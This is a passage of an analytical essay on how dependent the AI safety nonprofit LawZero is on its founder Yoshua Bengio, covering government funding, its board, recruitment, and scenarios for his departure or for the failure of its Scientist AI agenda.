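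The two governments, which had their own reasons to contribute, have committed up to about six times as much as all of that. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country needed its own infrastructure for safety research when he announced a letter of intent in February 2026, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. The same month, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mentioned LawZero as background to a wider technology agreement. Ramadori made some of the requests for federal money himself. But Solomon has appeared with Bengio at public events, and a minister would be less likely to do that with an unknown researcher.

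Public money makes LawZero less dependent on its founder's admirers, but it could expose the institute to government pressure, because two governments may now become by far its largest funders. LawZero said at its launch that it was a nonprofit so that market and government pressures would not compromise its work on safety.

The money could keep LawZero open for a long time, whoever leads it. If 100 employees cost C$250,000 each per year, the full C$300 million would pay them for twelve years. But computing will probably take a large share, and LawZero may receive less than the full amount, because LawZero (2026) describes the commitment as "up to" C$300 million. Its one other source of computing is a donation from the chip company NVIDIA, announced in July (LawZero, 2026).

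Sales might eventually help too, as sales of serums and vaccines helped the Institut Pasteur after its founder's death. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The most likely product is a guardrail that other companies could attach to their own models. Catherine Saine, LawZero's vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that the organization had not decided how people would use its work, so this income is still uncertain.

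### Recruits and reputation

On its recruitment page, LawZero attributes its scientific direction to methods that Bengio proposed and calls him the world's most cited AI researcher. Many of the research team have connections to Mila, according to BetaKit's *BrainBox AI CEO Sam Ramadori joins Yoshua Bengio's LawZero*, and some, like Serban, knew Bengio long before LawZero existed. Kim and Kim found that start-up employees who had worked with a founder longest were the most likely to leave after the founder did, so these colleagues may be the hardest to keep if Bengio left.

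Growth would change this quickly. If LawZero goes from 40 people to 100 in a year and nobody leaves, 60% of the staff will have been there for less than a year. The new staff will know Bengio less well, and many will report to somebody else, though they may still have come because of him.

LawZero's standing with outsiders depends even more on Yoshua Bengio. He is the most-cited living scientist in any field, according to his website. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which draws on more than 100 experts, and has addressed the UN Security Council about uncontrolled AI. A new scientific director would not inherit his reputation or his role as chair.

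LawZero has recruited other well-known people, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari for its board and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, for its advisory council. Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, joined the council later, according to LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand*. These recruits could help a successor to Bengio get meetings with ministers but could not vouch for the mathematics.

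### What the board can do

Bengio holds one of the six seats on the board that LawZero (2026) announced on 15 January 2026. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs it. The other members are Yuval Noah Harari; Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Sir John Rose, formerly of Rolls-Royce. If each director has one vote, the other directors can overrule Bengio or replace him.

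The board would find it harder to judge whether it should, because no other director is an AI researcher. Pisano runs Mila, an AI institute, but her background is in strategy and managing people. LawZero is based in Mila's building and Bengio advises Mila, so her two organizations could want different things from him.

Bengio seems to have wanted the board mainly for a different purpose, to help guide LawZero if its work succeeded. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix for AI's biggest risks*, that LawZero would have to decide whom to work with and how to keep its technology from becoming "a tool of domination". The board's stated priorities for its first year were fundraising, computing and a larger presence abroad.

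Bridgespan, the consultancy behind the survey of founder successions, helped LawZero recruit the directors and improve its governance, along with the search firm Egon Zehnder and a law firm. Someone from Bridgespan very likely mentioned succession. But no succession plan for LawZero or funding condition tied to Bengio appears to be public, though both could exist in private. A government that commits this much money might well want a say if the scientific director left, and a press release probably wouldn't mention such a condition.

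It is also unclear who LawZero's legal members are. Members normally elect the directors of a Canadian nonprofit corporation, and Gail O'Brien, for example, chaired a board while the founder was the only member. If Bengio were LawZero's only member, his one vote in six would greatly understate his control.

### How Bengio stepped back at Mila

Bengio has already handed over one institute. When he launched LawZero, he planned to step down as Mila's scientific director, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*, and he is now Mila's scientific adviser. Mila already had professors with their own students and grants, a chief executive and public funding. It can also make large agreements as an institution, such as its agreement with Hypertec and 5C for a $250 million campus and computing hub. At LawZero, Ramadori has a role equivalent to Mila's chief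 executive, and public funding will soon follow, but LawZero has nothing like Mila's professors. The handover at Mila shows that Bengio is willing to give up a top post, but it is too recent to show whether Mila's research will stay as good. A closer parallel to LawZero may be Lester Brown's second institute, which he founded to promote his own plan and closed when he retired.

### If Bengio left suddenly

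LawZero would probably stay open for at least a few years if Bengio died or became too ill to work. Ramadori could keep paying salaries and dealing with the governments, and the researchers could finish the projects they had begun. The Hudson Institute nearly closed after Herman Kahn's sudden death because it was already short of money, which LawZero currently is not. Early American magazines were more likely to close once a founding editor had left, but they had to sell subscriptions to survive.

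The research would be in more danger. When eminent life scientists died, their co-authors published less, although most had worked with them only loosely. LawZero's staff work on Bengio's main project in the same office, so their output could fall considerably more. Such declines are gradual, so LawZero might look healthy, with a full payroll and a Berlin office, long after it had run out of his ideas.

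After star life scientists died, outsiders brought fresh ideas into the subfields those stars had dominated. There is less reason to expect the same without Bengio. He admitted to Goldman that few people who work on catastrophic risks from AI share his optimism about a technical fix, so he is probably not keeping many researchers out. Losing him might instead leave Scientist AI with fewer defenders.

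If LawZero could not continue alone, Mila would be the obvious organization to absorb it, much as Oregon State University took over Linus Pauling's institute. The staff would not have to change buildings. But LawZero would lose its independence, and Mila would have to decide how important Scientist AI was compared with its professors' other work.

This is all a guess based on quite different cases. The co-authors were medical researchers with jobs elsewhere, and nobody has measured what happens when a well-funded AI laboratory loses its founder in its second year. The direction of the effect is more believable than any estimate of its size.

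### If he became an adviser in a few years

A planned change of scientific director looks much safer than an unplanned one, and Bengio's record at Mila makes it plausible. In the Bridgespan survey, people were most often satisfied when the founder kept a role and an insider took over. Among the insiders, Richardson and Fornasiere are better known for research, and Beaudoin and Serban for running companies, so LawZero might do better to divide the job than to look for one person who can do all of it.

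The timing of a handover would matter a good deal. ARC had a goal that anyone could check while Christiano was away, but LawZero does not yet have one. If its guardrail works, engineers could measure how many harmful actions it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks, and the staff would need Bengio's judgement less. A successor who took over before then would have to finish an unproven design while persuading two governments that it was worth finishing.

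Bengio would also have to decide what to give up. If he stayed on the board, the new director would answer in part to the man who invented the programme. If he kept only a small laboratory, his successor would be freer, though staff could still take their questions to him. Bengio might also want the job back one day, as Christiano did.

The evidence for this case is weak too. Bridgespan's founders mostly ran ordinary charities, and ARC is one very small group.

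### If he stayed and the agenda failed

Founders can also do harm by staying, and studies of departures cannot measure this. Scientist AI could fail in several ways. Researchers might find that dangerous Predictors are common among those that score well, and Bengio and colleagues accept that this would refute a claim that R was small. Researchers might also never label text reliably enough. The system might work but go unused because it makes worse predictions than ordinary models, or it might arrive too late.

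Ramadori told Patriquin that his colleagues would still be "opening champagne bottles" if everyone else's models became so safe that hardly anyone needed LawZero's.

The unwelcome kinds would be harder to recognize. Pauling kept believing in vitamin C after the evidence turned against it, and Bengio is also very confident. He told Goldman that his work at LawZero had made him sure people could build AI without hidden goals. The people best placed to disagree with him work for him, and his fellow directors are not AI researchers. The governments could withhold money, but a minister who has presented LawZero as a national achievement may not want to.

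There is some evidence on the other side. In the same interview, Bengio said that AI researchers avoid thoughts that threaten their self-image, and that he had done so too. He then changed his mind about the dangers of his life's work and redirected his research in 2023. Few scientists of his age and reputation have done anything similar. This is a better reason to trust him than his citation count, although people find it easier to leave a field for their own new idea than to give up that idea later.

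At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two leaders lost faith in their research and took the organization in a new direction. Bengio could do the same at LawZero. The board could make this more likely by agreeing now, with outside scientists, on which results would count as failure and when to look for them. Pauling and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are too few cases to show how often founders respond well to bad news.

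### The argument for relying on him

One can object to treating Bengio's importance as a weakness, because LawZero would not exist without it. An unknown researcher with the same plan would probably not have raised US$30 million before launch or spoken to the Security Council. Most safety researchers doubt that a technical fix is close, and most companies are building agents that act on their own, so someone with unusual standing had to make the case for a different approach. If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, as Bengio fears, an institute that spent those years making itself independent of its founder might have addressed the less urgent risk.

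The objection is largely right about how LawZero began. Funders in this field do back people, as they did with the early grant to Geoffrey Irving's Resolution. But it is a weaker argument about what LawZero should do now. Jonas Salk used his fame to recruit scientists who had reputations of their own, and they kept his institute going when he could not. Bengio could use his reputation to recruit such scientists to LawZero while he is still there.

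Recruiting a scientist good enough to replace Bengio is risky, because that person could probably raise money for a separate laboratory, as Irving did, and might disagree with Bengio about Scientist AI. But LawZero already plans to hire dozens of people in the next year, and one of them could be a deputy scientific director with a budget for research that Bengio had not chosen.
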